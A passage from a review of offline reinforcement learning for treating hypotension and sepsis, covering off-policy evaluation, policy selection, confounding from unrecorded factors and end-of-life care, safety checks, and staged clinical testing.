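An estimator only has to rank policies correctly to be useful for choosing among them. Tang and Wiens tested how well estimators do this in a sepsis simulator where they could calculate each policy's true value. The simulated patients have four vital signs and may have diabetes. The eight possible actions are combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, and the reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death. They trained 96 policies by varying the number and size of layers, the learning rate and the length of training. They ranked the policies with each estimator on 10,000 validation patients and repeated the experiment ten times.

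The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Score used to rank the policies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling (WIS) | 0.74 |
| Simulator learned from the records | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| The learning algorithm's own Q-values or training error | below 0.3 |

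The learned simulator gave almost every policy a value near zero but still ranked them moderately well, so an estimate too inaccurate to report can still be useful for choosing between policies. The doubly robust estimator ranked policies worse than either of the methods it combines. The policy it picked sometimes had a value more than 0.5 below that of the best candidate, on a scale from −1 to 1. Sharma and colleagues used an estimator from this family for their hypotension policies. If they also used it to choose their settings, the choice may have been poor.

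With every estimator, at least one of the five top-ranked policies was about as good as the best of the 96. This suggests that even when a ranking is noisy, clinicians could inspect the top few policies and reject any that make no medical sense.

FQE is also the slowest option, because each candidate needs its own series of fitted models, whereas WIS uses one model of the clinicians' choices for all of them. Tang and Wiens therefore tried using WIS to cut the 96 policies to 24 and FQE to choose among those. This did as well as running FQE on all 96, or slightly better, with roughly a quarter of the FQE computation. With only 500 validation patients, the number in the Decision Points study, it did worse than FQE alone, probably because WIS discarded good policies by chance. When there are only a handful of candidates, as in that study, running FQE on all of them is practical.

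These rankings come from unusually favourable data. The simulated clinicians chose treatments at random, so every treatment was common in every state, and the records had no missing values or hidden causes. When Tang and Wiens replaced the random clinicians with near-optimal ones who rarely varied their choices, the selected policies were slightly worse. Their simulator also ran for at most 20 time steps per patient, compared with about 58 in the Decision Points data.

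Nie and colleagues had less success with FQE. They used records of 1,000 patients from a version of the same simulator that hides part of the patient's state. A method that relied on FQE chose poor policies, which they attribute to a badly fitting model and too little data. Hospital records also omit part of the patient's state, so FQE's lead in the Tang and Wiens study may not hold for hypotension. Nobody can check this on MIMIC-IV, because the true values of the policies are unknown.

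FQE also has settings, such as the size of its model and the number of rounds. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers usually need information from outside the offline data to set them. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) and *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) both address how to choose an evaluation model. Newer estimators may also help. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, estimate the whole range of returns a policy might produce and report more accurate averages than standard methods. More accurate values should improve rankings, but the simulator results show that they don't always do so.

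*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* reports four estimates for each policy, from a learned simulator, FQE, WIS and a doubly robust method, because each errs in a different way. This is safer than relying on a single estimator, as long as researchers decide beforehand what to do when the four disagree.

### One split or several

The split also adds randomness. Suppose only three patients in the records received the treatment that works best. A random half-and-half split puts all three on the same side 25% of the time. If they are all in the training half, the validation half can't be used to check that the treatment works, and if they are all in the validation half, the algorithm can't learn it. With five random splits, the chance that all of them fail this way is about 0.1%.

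Nie and colleagues built a procedure called Split-Select-Retrain on this idea. It divides the patients at random several times, learns and scores a policy for every setting in each split, averages each setting's scores across the splits, and picks the setting with the highest average. It then uses that setting to learn a final policy from all the patients. Nie and colleagues compared it with other ways of choosing among up to 540 candidate settings. The table gives the true score of the chosen policy in two versions of the sepsis simulator.

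| Way of choosing | 200 patients, full state | 1,000 patients, part of the state hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament between FQE models | −19.32 | −1.92 |
| Cross-validation, 2 parts | −10.26 | 0.74 |
| Cross-validation, 5 parts | −20.32 | −1.92 |
| 2 random splits | −13.01 | 2.40 |
| 5 random splits | −7.85 | 6.75 |
| Best possible choice | −1.94 | 7.86 |

With 1,000 patients, a single split did worst of all the methods tried. Five-fold cross-validation did badly because each validation group held only a fifth of the patients, too few for an off-policy estimate. Repeated splits still had an advantage with 5,000 patients, but a smaller one. The Decision Points study trained on 500 patients and apparently used one split, so its choice of settings is probably unstable.

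Retraining on all the patients makes fuller use of a small dataset, but Decision Points RL then needs an adjustment because its threshold is a number of cases. If researchers chose a threshold of 50 with 500 training patients and then retrained on 1,000, each neighbourhood would hold about twice as many cases. More treatments would meet the threshold, and the method would defer less often than the policy they had validated. They would have to raise the threshold to about 100 to keep the same behaviour.

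Nie and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on all patients also leaves none for an unbiased estimate of the final policy's performance. Setting the test patients aside before any splitting solves this problem.

### A careful selection for diuretics

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of drugs that make the kidneys remove more fluid. They used 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in which patients needed extra oxygen. Their policy decides once a day whether to give the drug, and the reward depends on survival. They developed it on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

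The team split the development data ten times and used Split-Select-Retrain with WIS as the score. They also treated the definition of the patient states as a setting, varying the number of states from 20 to 160. They rejected any candidate with an effective sample size below 10% of the validation group. The policy deferred to the clinicians in states where the choice of treatment made little difference to the estimated outcome, and the cut-off for deferring was another setting.

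The final policy has 60 states. It defers in 36, recommends the clinicians' more common choice in 22, and recommends their less common choice in 2. In those two states it always recommends the drug, which clinicians gave about a third of the time. On the 2019 patients, estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, so the evidence for a benefit is borderline. The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half the test group and far larger than in most of the sepsis studies.

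Among the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. This figure needs more caution because reaching those states depends partly on earlier treatment, so the policy might change who is in the group.

The team also removed parts of the procedure one at a time and reported the worst result that each reduced version produced:

| Deferral | Data splits | State definitions tried | Estimated mortality | Resamples in which it beat the clinicians |
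|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | No usable policy | None |
| Yes | One | One | 7.46% | 20% |
| Yes | One | Several | 6.24% | 45% |
| Yes | Several | One | 6.00% | 71% |
| Yes | Several | Several | 5.70% | 97% |

Without deferral, no candidate reached the minimum effective sample size. A team that used only one split and one state definition could by chance have ended up with a policy that looked worse than the clinicians' own.

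The design still has weaknesses. Lee and colleagues split the data by hospital stay rather than by patient, and their 23,945 patients had about 1.5 stays each, so some people were probably in both the training and validation groups. They used only one estimator for selection, although three others gave similar results for the final policy. Some of the 2019 patients may also have had earlier stays in the development data. The data come from one hospital, and Lee and colleagues accept that unrecorded causes may have affected the results. They describe their result as a way to find policies worth testing on patients.

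### Many papers, the same patients

A team that follows every step above can still report a biased result if other teams have studied the same patients. All the hypotension policies described so far were learned from patients at the same Boston hospital, as were many policies for other treatments, including the tube-feeding policy in *DeepEN* (2025). Teams often test on patients that other teams used for training, and anyone who has read the earlier papers knows which features, filters and thresholds gave good results on those patients.

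Sharma and colleagues, for example, reused the feature weights of Gottesman and colleagues. The resulting leak of information from the held-out patients is probably small, because a specialist set those weights by judgement, but the weights are one of several choices fixed before Sharma and colleagues divided their patients.

Selective publication can also make results look too good, even if each team uses its own test group only once. Suppose 20 teams each test one policy that is no better than usual care, and only the best result is published. If the errors are independent, that result will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average.

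The choice of estimator widens the search further. Luo and colleagues list sepsis studies that used WIS, several versions of the doubly robust method, and predicted returns alone. A team that can choose among three estimators and three rewards after seeing the results can pick from nine scores for each policy. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review, describes evaluation in this field as largely inconsistent and recommends a standard benchmark. A public benchmark would fix the estimator and the reward, but more teams would test their policies on the same patients. The benchmark would work better if the organisers kept the test patients secret and scored the submitted policies themselves.

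### Testing at another hospital

Data from a different hospital can reveal errors that a random split hides, because charting, doctors' habits and patients all differ between hospitals. Pei and colleagues found that their sepsis policy's estimated gain in Beijing was about a quarter of its gain in Boston. The Beijing group was small, so chance could explain part of the drop.

Research on kidney replacement therapy (machines that clean the blood when the kidneys fail) has gone further than research on hypotension in using data beyond MIMIC-IV. *Optimized Renal Replacement Therapy Decisions in Intensive Care* used MIMIC-IV and a dataset from the Medical University of Vienna. *Personalizing renal replacement therapy initiation in the intensive care unit* (2024) validated its learned strategy on data from the AKIKI randomised trials. Trial data are especially valuable because patients were assigned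 to strategies at random, so the difference between the arms cannot be due to doctors choosing treatment based on signs that went unrecorded. ARISE FLUIDS could serve the same purpose for hypotension if its investigators shared patient records, but only for the choice between its two strategies, not for hourly doses. In septic shock, OVISS also tested its vasopressin rule at other hospitals.

Data from a second hospital does not by itself remove confounding. If doctors at both hospitals hold back fluid when they hear crackles in the lungs, and neither database records the crackles, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction. Agreement between hospitals is stronger evidence when their doctors have different habits.

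Researchers also need to say whether they are scoring the frozen policy at the new hospital or repeating the learning procedure on that hospital's records. Repeating the procedure tests the method, but it produces a different policy that needs its own validation. The distinction matters a great deal for Decision Points RL, because its policy is a search through stored Boston patients. To test it unchanged, the second hospital would have to use the Boston records, with the same features and scaling. Its own patients might have few neighbours in those records, and the method would then defer even more often than the 95% that Sharma and colleagues report. Deferring would also mean following the second hospital's doctors instead of Boston's.

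## When the learned policy differs from clinicians

A learned policy may recommend a vasopressor for patients whom most clinicians left untreated. The clinicians may have been too slow, in which case the policy would help. Or they may have had a good reason to wait that nobody entered in the database. The records can look the same in both cases, so a higher estimated value for the policy doesn't show which explanation is right, even on held-out patients.

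### Sicker patients get more of the drug

Confounding by indication can make a helpful treatment look harmful. In this invented example, 1,000 patients have a MAP below 65 mmHg, and a vasopressor lowers each patient's risk of death. Doctors give it mostly to patients with high lactate, who are sicker.

| | Vasopressor | No vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate (400 patients) | 128 of 320 died (40%) | 40 of 80 died (50%) |
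| Normal lactate (600 patients) | 6 of 120 died (5%) | 48 of 480 died (10%) |
| All patients | 134 of 440 died (30.5%) | 88 of 560 died (15.7%) |

An algorithm that puts all 1,000 patients in one state learns only from the bottom row, where treated patients died almost twice as often as untreated ones, so it would recommend no treatment. Under that policy 260 patients would die, compared with 222 under the doctors' care and 190 if everyone received the drug.

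*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes how grouping sicker and healthier patients into the same state biases sepsis policies against fluids and vasopressors. It addresses this by describing each patient in more detail, including the past 12 hours of treatment. That works if the database holds whatever the doctors used to judge severity. If they relied on unrecorded signs, such as mottled skin and cold hands, researchers have only the combined results for sicker and healthier patients.

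This error may also partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' policies recommended leaving the most severely hypotensive patients untreated, since treated and untreated patients in the same cluster could differ by up to one standard deviation on each feature.

The bias can also favour a treatment, as in the earlier example of a vasopressor that doctors gave mostly to patients with strong hearts.

### When severity leaks into the reward

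*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke study mentioned earlier, reports a less obvious form of the problem. Kihun Rhee used conservative Q-learning to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) gave the learned policy an advantage of 0.0069 over the clinicians. With an added penalty for early worsening, the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which many readers would take as strong evidence.

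Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability and chance of early worsening from information that did not involve treatment. The new reward used only the difference between the actual and predicted results, and the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). In a separate analysis of one-year disability, the same kind of adjustment reduced the advantage from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

In the table above, 58% of high-lactate patients and 91% of normal-lactate patients survived overall, so the adjustment gives a survivor with high lactate a score of 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 and a survivor with normal lactate 0.09. Even with all patients grouped into one state, treated patients now average 2.5 points above expectation (per 100 patients) and untreated patients 2.0 points below it, so the drug correctly looks helpful. But the 4.5-point gap understates the true benefit, which is 7 points across all patients,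 because the expected survival rates already include some of the drug's benefit and subtracting them removes part of it. Rhee estimates that the stroke adjustment could remove up to 27% of any real benefit.

The stroke result is good evidence that the original evaluation was unreliable. Subtracting a prediction that depends only on admission data lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so in an accurate evaluation the gap between two policies would not change. A large drop in the gap suggests that the patient state left out part of the severity or that the fitted model represented it badly. But some of the drop may have occurred because the adjusted reward left out the original reward's extra terms for death and for a very good recovery.

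Even before the adjustment, the apparent gain of 0.0101 was only 6% of the smallest difference that matters to patients on this reward scale, which is about 0.167. Hypotension studies that use survival as the reward could make the same check with little extra work, by predicting each patient's risk of death at the first low reading and learning from the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes.

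### What the doctor knew and the chart did not

A patient might have a MAP of 55 and a lactate of 4 after abdominal surgery, with her surgical drain filling with blood. Her doctor orders a transfusion and calls the surgeon. The 29 features in the Decision Points study don't include haemoglobin, heart rate or drain output, so her nearest neighbours in the records may be patients with septic shock who did well on a vasopressor. A vasopressor recommended on that basis would raise her pressure for a while and could delay the operation she needs.

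A second litre of fluid would be a mistake for a patient with heart failure who has a MAP of 58 after the first litre and whose heart is barely contracting on bedside ultrasound. Similar patients in the records mostly improved after a second litre, but in this patient the fluid would collect in the lungs.

The chart can also misstate how much fluid a patient has. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* points out that electronic records cannot capture insensible losses, the water that leaves through skin and breath. A tool may therefore advise more fluid for a patient who the clinician can see already has too much.

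It is sometimes unclear whether the clinician or the policy made the better choice. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure probably dropped because of sedation for a breathing tube. The clinician gave only a vasopressor, while the policy recommended fluid as well. The researchers think the fluid might have helped because the patient's lactate was high. The clinician may have expected the sedative to wear off or overlooked the lactate.

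*Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) proposes asking the people who assign treatments which unrecorded factors influenced them. Its worked example is the decision to put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. For hypotension, researchers could show doctors cases where a policy differs from clinical practice and ask what they would check at the bedside before choosing. Their answers would identify variables to look for in the notes or start recording. This method would miss reasons that doctors can't put into words.

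### Recommendations near death

Decisions to limit care are probably the most important missing information, because sicker patients usually get more treatment and these decisions reverse that pattern. Two sepsis studies show that this can affect a learned policy in opposite ways.

In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) learned hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor from MIMIC-III. They used distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments along the way for changes in organ failure.

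For patients who later died, the learned agents consistently recommended vasopressors, and more often as death approached. Clinicians gave them about 40% of the time on average, and much less in the last ten hours. The pattern persisted when the team changed the learning algorithm and how it sampled the data, and required a set share of the separately trained networks to agree before recommending the drug.

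One reading is that clinicians undertreat these patients. The agents recommended vasopressors more often as blood pressure fell, which makes physiological sense, while clinicians' use followed pressure less closely. Clinicians did give vasopressors more often to patients with high organ failure scores, but this is partly because receiving a vasopressor raises the score. Nanayakkara and colleagues say that these patients could benefit from more frequent treatment, but that this needs clinical verification.

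The paper also suggests that families and doctors may have decided to stop life support, decisions that the training data did not record. The timing fits this explanation well, since a doctor who was merely slow to start a drug would have no reason to withdraw it in a patient's last hours.

Withdrawal of treatment could also have produced the recommendation itself. The agents gave "no treatment" the highest chance of death in these states, which Nanayakkara and colleagues interpret as a sign that even an hour without treatment can be fatal. But the records would also link "no vasopressor" with death if doctors had stopped treatment because patients were already dying, since death usually follows soon after.

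Withdrawal of care probably explains most of the gap in the last ten hours. The earlier gap is harder to explain, and some of it may reflect real delays in treatment. The team's checks can't tell these explanations apart because every version learned from the same records. A better test would be to find the hour when each patient's goals of care changed, remove everything after it and train again. If the agents still recommended vasopressors far more often than clinicians gave them, undertreatment would become more plausible.

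### Learning to withdraw treatment

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* describes the opposite error, in which a model copies the withdrawal. Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao audited two models trained on MIMIC-III. One was a decision transformer that imitates clinicians and takes their previous doses as input. The other, which Ren and Liao designed, leaves out previous doses, gives less weight to the most common actions and includes a conservative Q-learning penalty.

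The main audit replaced every test patient's lactate with each of 15 fixed values in turn, from very low to very high, and kept everything else as recorded. Sepsis guidelines use high lactate as a sign that a patient needs more resuscitation. The imitation model's treatment intensity fell to about 15% below its starting level at moderate to high lactate and partly recovered at the highest values. The other model's intensity rose steadily, by about 10% in total.

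The usual measures favoured the model that failed:

| | Imitation model | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Error in copying clinicians' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Value by FQE | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Treatment as lactate rises | Falls, then partly recovers | Rises |

Another audit lowered MAP on its own, then lowered it together with a rising heart rate and lactate. The second situation is more dangerous and should lead to a sharper increase in vasopressor, as it did with the safeguarded model. The imitation model responded almost identically to both situations. When applied to MIMIC-IV patients without retraining, it recommended less vasopressor in the more dangerous one.

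The audit shows that the imitation model behaves wrongly, but it doesn't show that comfort care is the reason. Ren and Liao had no labels for goals of care, so they could not check whether the effect disappears when dying patients are excluded. The measure of treatment intensity combines fluid and vasopressor, so the lactate audit alone can't show which of the two the model reduced. The test patients were also artificial, because the researchers changed their lactate but not their past doses.

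The comfort-care explanation is still plausible. The study cites a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. A policy learned from one hospital's data could therefore incorporate that hospital's end-of-life practice as if it were a treatment for shock.

A recommendation to restart a vasopressor for a patient receiving comfort care would be distressing, but any doctor who knew the plan would reject it. A recommendation to reduce the dose for a patient who could survive is the more dangerous error, especially if it looks like routine weaning.

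### Better pressure, less blood flow

MAP is roughly blood flow multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. If a patient's heart pumps 5 litres a minute against a resistance of 12 units, her MAP is 60. A high vasopressor dose might raise the resistance to 18 and reduce the flow to 4 litres a minute, giving a MAP of 72. If her urine output is low, the reward designed by Gottesman and colleagues rises from −0.05 to 0, the best possible score, although her organs receive 20% less blood. The fingers and gut, whose vessels tighten most, could lose blood supply without any effect on the reward.

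Trials have found the same mismatch between pressure and outcome. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* describes a trial of 546C88 in 797 patients with septic shock. The drug raises pressure by blocking nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels. The investigators stopped the trial early because 59% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 49% on placebo. Excessive narrowing of the vessels may have caused many of the extra deaths. *Vasopressor Therapy* reports that the drug did raise blood pressure. An algorithm trained on that trial's records with a MAP reward would therefore probably have recommended it. *A new perspective on NO pathway in sepsis and ADMA lowering* reports that a related drug, L-NAME, raised pressure but reduced the heart's output.

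These drugs work differently from norepinephrine, so the trials don't show that norepinephrine does the same harm at ordinary doses. Trials of higher pressure targets give weaker evidence of harm. *Optimal target blood pressure in critically ill adult patients with vasodilatory shock* (Yoshimoto, Fukui and colleagues, 2022) pooled three trials with 3,357 patients and found no significant difference in deaths between higher and lower targets (risk ratio 1.06, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.16). The later OPTPRESS trial compared targets of 80–85 and 65–70 mmHg in patients aged 65 or over at 29 Japanese hospitals and also found no survival benefit from the higher target, according to *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*.

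A learned policy may also raise blood pressure sooner than clinicians do. Wieruszewski and Jozwiak (2026), in *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock*, note that guidelines make no formal recommendation on how fast to reach the target pressure. Reviewers therefore have no agreed standard for judging this difference.

Researchers can reduce the risk by checking outcomes that the reward leaves out. *POPCORN* (2020), a hypotension method with a similar MAP reward, tested its models on a second reward that included lactate. MedGym, the simulator from Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), also scores safety separately. Loss of blood supply to a finger is harder to check, because a nurse may describe it only in a note.

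### Patients and drugs outside the records

A policy's training data may also lack the kinds of patients it is used on or the treatments they need. Gottesman and colleagues excluded surgical units from their cohort. After heart surgery, blood can collect around the heart and compress it, and must then be drained. Medical patients with the same MAP and urine output mostly have other problems, so their records are a poor guide to treating this condition.

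New drugs cause a similar problem. Methylene blue, which acts on the nitric oxide pathway, allowed patients to stop vasopressors sooner in a trial of 91 people with septic shock, according to *Vasopressor Therapy*. Suppose a patient receives it and her norepinephrine dose falls to zero with a MAP of 68. If the conversion to norepinephrine equivalents has no entry for methylene blue, the policy classes her as recovered and on no drugs.

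Nanayakkara and colleagues measured uncertainty by training several networks on different samples of the data and comparing their estimates. The estimates differed more for unusual patients and those near death, so a tool could flag these cases or defer to clinicians. This check uses only what the database records. A patient with bleeding around the brain may need a deliberately high blood pressure to keep blood flowing through narrowed vessels, yet have ordinary vital signs and laboratory results, in which case the networks would give similar but wrong estimates.

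### How strong an unrecorded cause would have to be

Researchers can't measure the effect of something nobody recorded, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. The most common approach for treatment policies limits how much an unrecorded factor u could change the odds of treatment:

1/Λ ≤ odds(a | s, u) / odds(a | s) ≤ Λ

The odds are the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment. If Λ (lambda) is 1, the recorded state s explains everything relevant. If Λ is 2 and a patient's estimated chance of receiving a vasopressor is 50% based on the records, the true chance could be anywhere from one third to two thirds.

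In a hypothetical group, half the patients received a vasopressor and 80% of them survived, compared with 75% of the others. Each treated patient would normally have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, but with Λ = 2 the weight could range from 1.5 to 3. In the worst case, every treated patient who died has a weight of 3, so deaths make up 0.2 × 3 / 2 = 30% of the total weight instead of 20%, and survival falls to 70%. A similar calculation gives the highest survival without the drug that is consistent with the records.

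| Λ | Lowest survival if all received the drug | Highest survival if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 1.42 | 75.8% | 78.7% |
| 2.48 | 65.2% | 82.5% |

An unrecorded factor that changed the odds of treatment by just 25% could therefore explain the whole five-point advantage.

The last two values of Λ come from Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), who studied sepsis patients from MIMIC-III in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*. They left out each recorded variable in turn and calculated how much the odds of treatment changed. The odds changed by at most a factor of 1.42 in 90% of cases and 2.48 in 99%. An analyst who believes that no missing variable matters more than the recorded ones could use these values as limits.

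Bruns-Smith and Zhou then learned policies that give the best result in the worst case allowed by Λ. With Λ = 1, the policy used a mix of treatments. As Λ rose, it recommended fluid alone less often and vasopressors more often. They note that this shift agrees with research on the risks of too much fluid, although ARISE FLUIDS has since found no clear difference in deaths between the two strategies.

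The main weakness is the choice of Λ, which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) says policymakers select from their prior beliefs. A decision to stop life support can change the odds of a vasopressor far more than any laboratory result, so values of Λ based on recorded variables may be much too low. The method also assumes that an unrecorded factor does not persist over time except as reflected in the recorded state, but heart failure lasts the whole stay. If such lasting factors are the main concern and the data fail a test of the assumption, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise collecting better measurements or using another kind of model.

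Worst-case bias from unrecorded factors also accumulates over many decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) avoids much of this accumulation by assuming that the unrecorded factor affects only one decision. In a sepsis simulation, its bound could still distinguish a policy with antibiotics from one without them up to a confounding level of 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a simpler bound. Hourly blood pressure decisions don't fit that assumption, but a policy that defers to clinicians in more than 95% of states has far fewer steps at which bias can enter.

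A high E-value can also be misleading. Rhee calculated this measure of how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The inflated stroke gain had an approximate E-value of 18.37, which suggests a very robust finding. The gain still disappeared after adjustment for severity, because the bias came through the reward and the E-value covers only unrecorded causes.

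### Hazard scenarios written by clinicians

Doctors can't name the best dose for every patient, but they can name some decisions that are nearly always dangerous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) does this for the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy described earlier. It defines four scenarios and counts how often clinicians made the dangerous choice in a subset of MIMIC-III.

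| Situation | Dangerous choice | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 |
| MAP above 95 | Maximum vasopressor, over 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| MAP 55 or less, CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
| MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained | Maximum fluid, over 240 mL an hour | 37.4% of 9,409 |

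The AI Clinician made the dangerous choice less often than clinicians in three scenarios, although the difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each dangerous choice. Clinicians had made 21,489 such choices, the original policy recommended 20,079, and the retrained policy recommended 18,929, which is still 88% of the clinicians' total.

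Festor and colleagues acknowledge limits in their labels. Low pressure was left untreated more often in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, which suggests doctors were tolerating it in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some dying patients remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them, and some high doses were probably deliberate, as in patients with bleeding around the brain. The scenarios also don't cover giving fluid to patients with heart failure.

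For a later simulation study, described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, three doctors wrote six sepsis cases with safe and unsafe recommendations. A pilot with other doctors found 93% agreement with their ratings. Agreement would probably be lower for doses between the safe and unsafe ones, where most differences between a learned policy and clinicians are likely to occur.

Ren and Liao's audits test whether a policy responds in the expected direction when a patient's measurements change, instead of judging single decisions, but they depend on the tester choosing the right expectation. One audit treats any response to random changes in creatinine as an error, although failing kidneys can be a reason to give less fluid. Ren and Liao describe their audits as a necessary screen and say that a policy that passes still needs testing on patients.

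### Hard limits on doses

A hard limit rules out a dangerous choice that a penalty would only make less attractive. Rhee's stroke system checked each recommendation against clinical guidelines before issuing it. About 6% broke a rule, and the check caught all of them. For hypotension, a hospital could block fluid boluses when a patient's oxygen needs are rising, or any reduction in vasopressor while MAP is below 60 mmHg.

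If software blocks the highest vasopressor dose for a patient with a MAP of 45 and then picks the best remaining option, it may recommend less drug than the patient is already receiving. When it blocks a recommendation, the software should leave the decision to the doctor. Limits on single doses don't prevent the slow build-up of fluid described earlier, so a hospital would also need to cap the running total. A fixed limit will sometimes be too low for patients who need unusually high doses, which is one reason OGSRL, the guarded method described earlier, sets its boundary according to the patient's condition.

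No limit catches an ordinary dose given for the wrong reason, such as a moderate vasopressor dose for the bleeding patient.

### Reviewing a short list of changes

Clinicians can look for those errors if the policy makes few enough changes to review. After clinicians commented on earlier versions, Zhang and colleagues improved their policy by adding features and restricting it to patients with a MAP below 65. The estimated gain of the policy trained on survival rose from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37 in the final one. Some of that rise may be selection bias if the team scored each version on the same test patients.

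A useful list would show, for each group of patients, what clinicians did, what the policy recommends, how many cases support each option, and how treated and untreated patients differed. Before reviewing the policy of Sharma and colleagues this way, researchers would have to group its recommendations for past patients.

Reviewers tend to judge a recommendation by current practice, so they will easily spot a policy that stops vasopressors in deep shock. But they are also more likely to approve a habit they share with the doctors in the records, and to reject a correct recommendation because it is unfamiliar. Reviewers could give a specific reason for each rejection, such as a suspected unrecorded cause, so that researchers can look for it in the notes.

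### The risk of never departing

All these checks push a policy towards current practice, and a policy that never departs from it cannot improve care. Some of the clinician errors that Festor and colleagues counted are probably real. Clinicians gave fluid at the maximum rate in over a third of the hours when septic patients had already retained more than 10 litres, which is hard to justify. The original AI Clinician did this less often, despite its weaknesses.

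The risk of departing from clinicians' practice also varies between patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* estimated from past records that an AI system's recommendations were better than the original clinicians' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. This supports departing from practice first in common, uncomplicated situations.

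Rejecting a good policy can do as much harm as accepting a bad one. In the invented table at the start of this section, treating nobody would cause 38 more deaths per 1,000 patients than the doctors' care, while treating everybody would prevent 32. A reviewer who rejected both policies would avoid the 38 extra deaths but fail to prevent the 32.

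## Testing a learned policy on real patients

Clinicians who review a policy can remove its most dangerous recommendations, but they can't tell whether the rest would help. To find out, doctors have to use its advice to treat patients, and researchers can work up to this in three steps. First, in a silent run, software computes recommendations for current patients and stores them without showing them to anyone. Next, the software shows its advice to doctors, who still make every decision. Finally, a randomised trial compares patients whose doctors receive the advice with patients whose doctors do not.

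Sharma and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Futoma and colleagues, and Chun tested their hypotension policies only on past records, and none of the policies had reached a silent run when the papers appeared. The closest evidence from real patients concerns when to add vasopressin in septic shock. One team learned a rule for this from hospital records, and another ran a large randomised trial comparing earlier with later vasopressin.

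### A silent run

Live software has to work from unfinished charts, while retrospective studies use finished ones. If a nurse draws blood for a lactate test at 10:00 and the result arrives at 10:40, a researcher who files the result under 10:00 lets the policy use it at 10:15, before any doctor had it. If a nurse starts norepinephrine at 10:15 in an emergency and enters it at 10:45, the chart at 10:30 shows blood pressure rising without any drug, and the software may recommend no treatment. Researchers can measure the effect of incomplete charts by running the policy again on the completed charts a week later and counting how many recommendations change.

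A silent run also shows how often a policy would act on current patients. Decision Points RL deferred in more than 95% of states in the Boston records, but that share might differ at another hospital or after practice has changed.

Clinicians can review the stored recommendations for dangerous ones. If they find none among n recommendations, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At three recommendations per patient, 100 patients would give 300 recommendations and an upper limit of 1%, and 1,000 patients would lower the limit to 0.1%. These are minimum numbers of patients, because recommendations for the same patient tend to be alike.

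A silent run can't measure benefit because it doesn't change anyone's treatment, and the records it produces have the same confounding as the old ones. But researchers can ask doctors about a decision on the day they made it, which could supply the reasons that Zhang and colleagues did not find in patients' notes. For example, a doctor might explain that a patient with a MAP of 57 received no vasopressor because the patient had just had a sedative.

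### Showing the advice to doctors

Off-policy estimates assume that doctors follow every recommendation. In practice they will follow some, and the benefit depends on which ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are better than the doctor's own plan and 20 are worse, and that each better one a doctor follows adds one point of benefit while each worse one subtracts four.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Total followed | Net benefit |
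|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who can tell them apart | 56 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Doctors who can't | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 | 0 |

Both groups follow 60% of the advice, so a hospital that recorded only that percentage would miss the difference. In simulations such as the one with six scripted sepsis cases, described earlier, researchers can deliberately include unsafe recommendations and see whether doctors reject them, which a hospital can't do with real patients.

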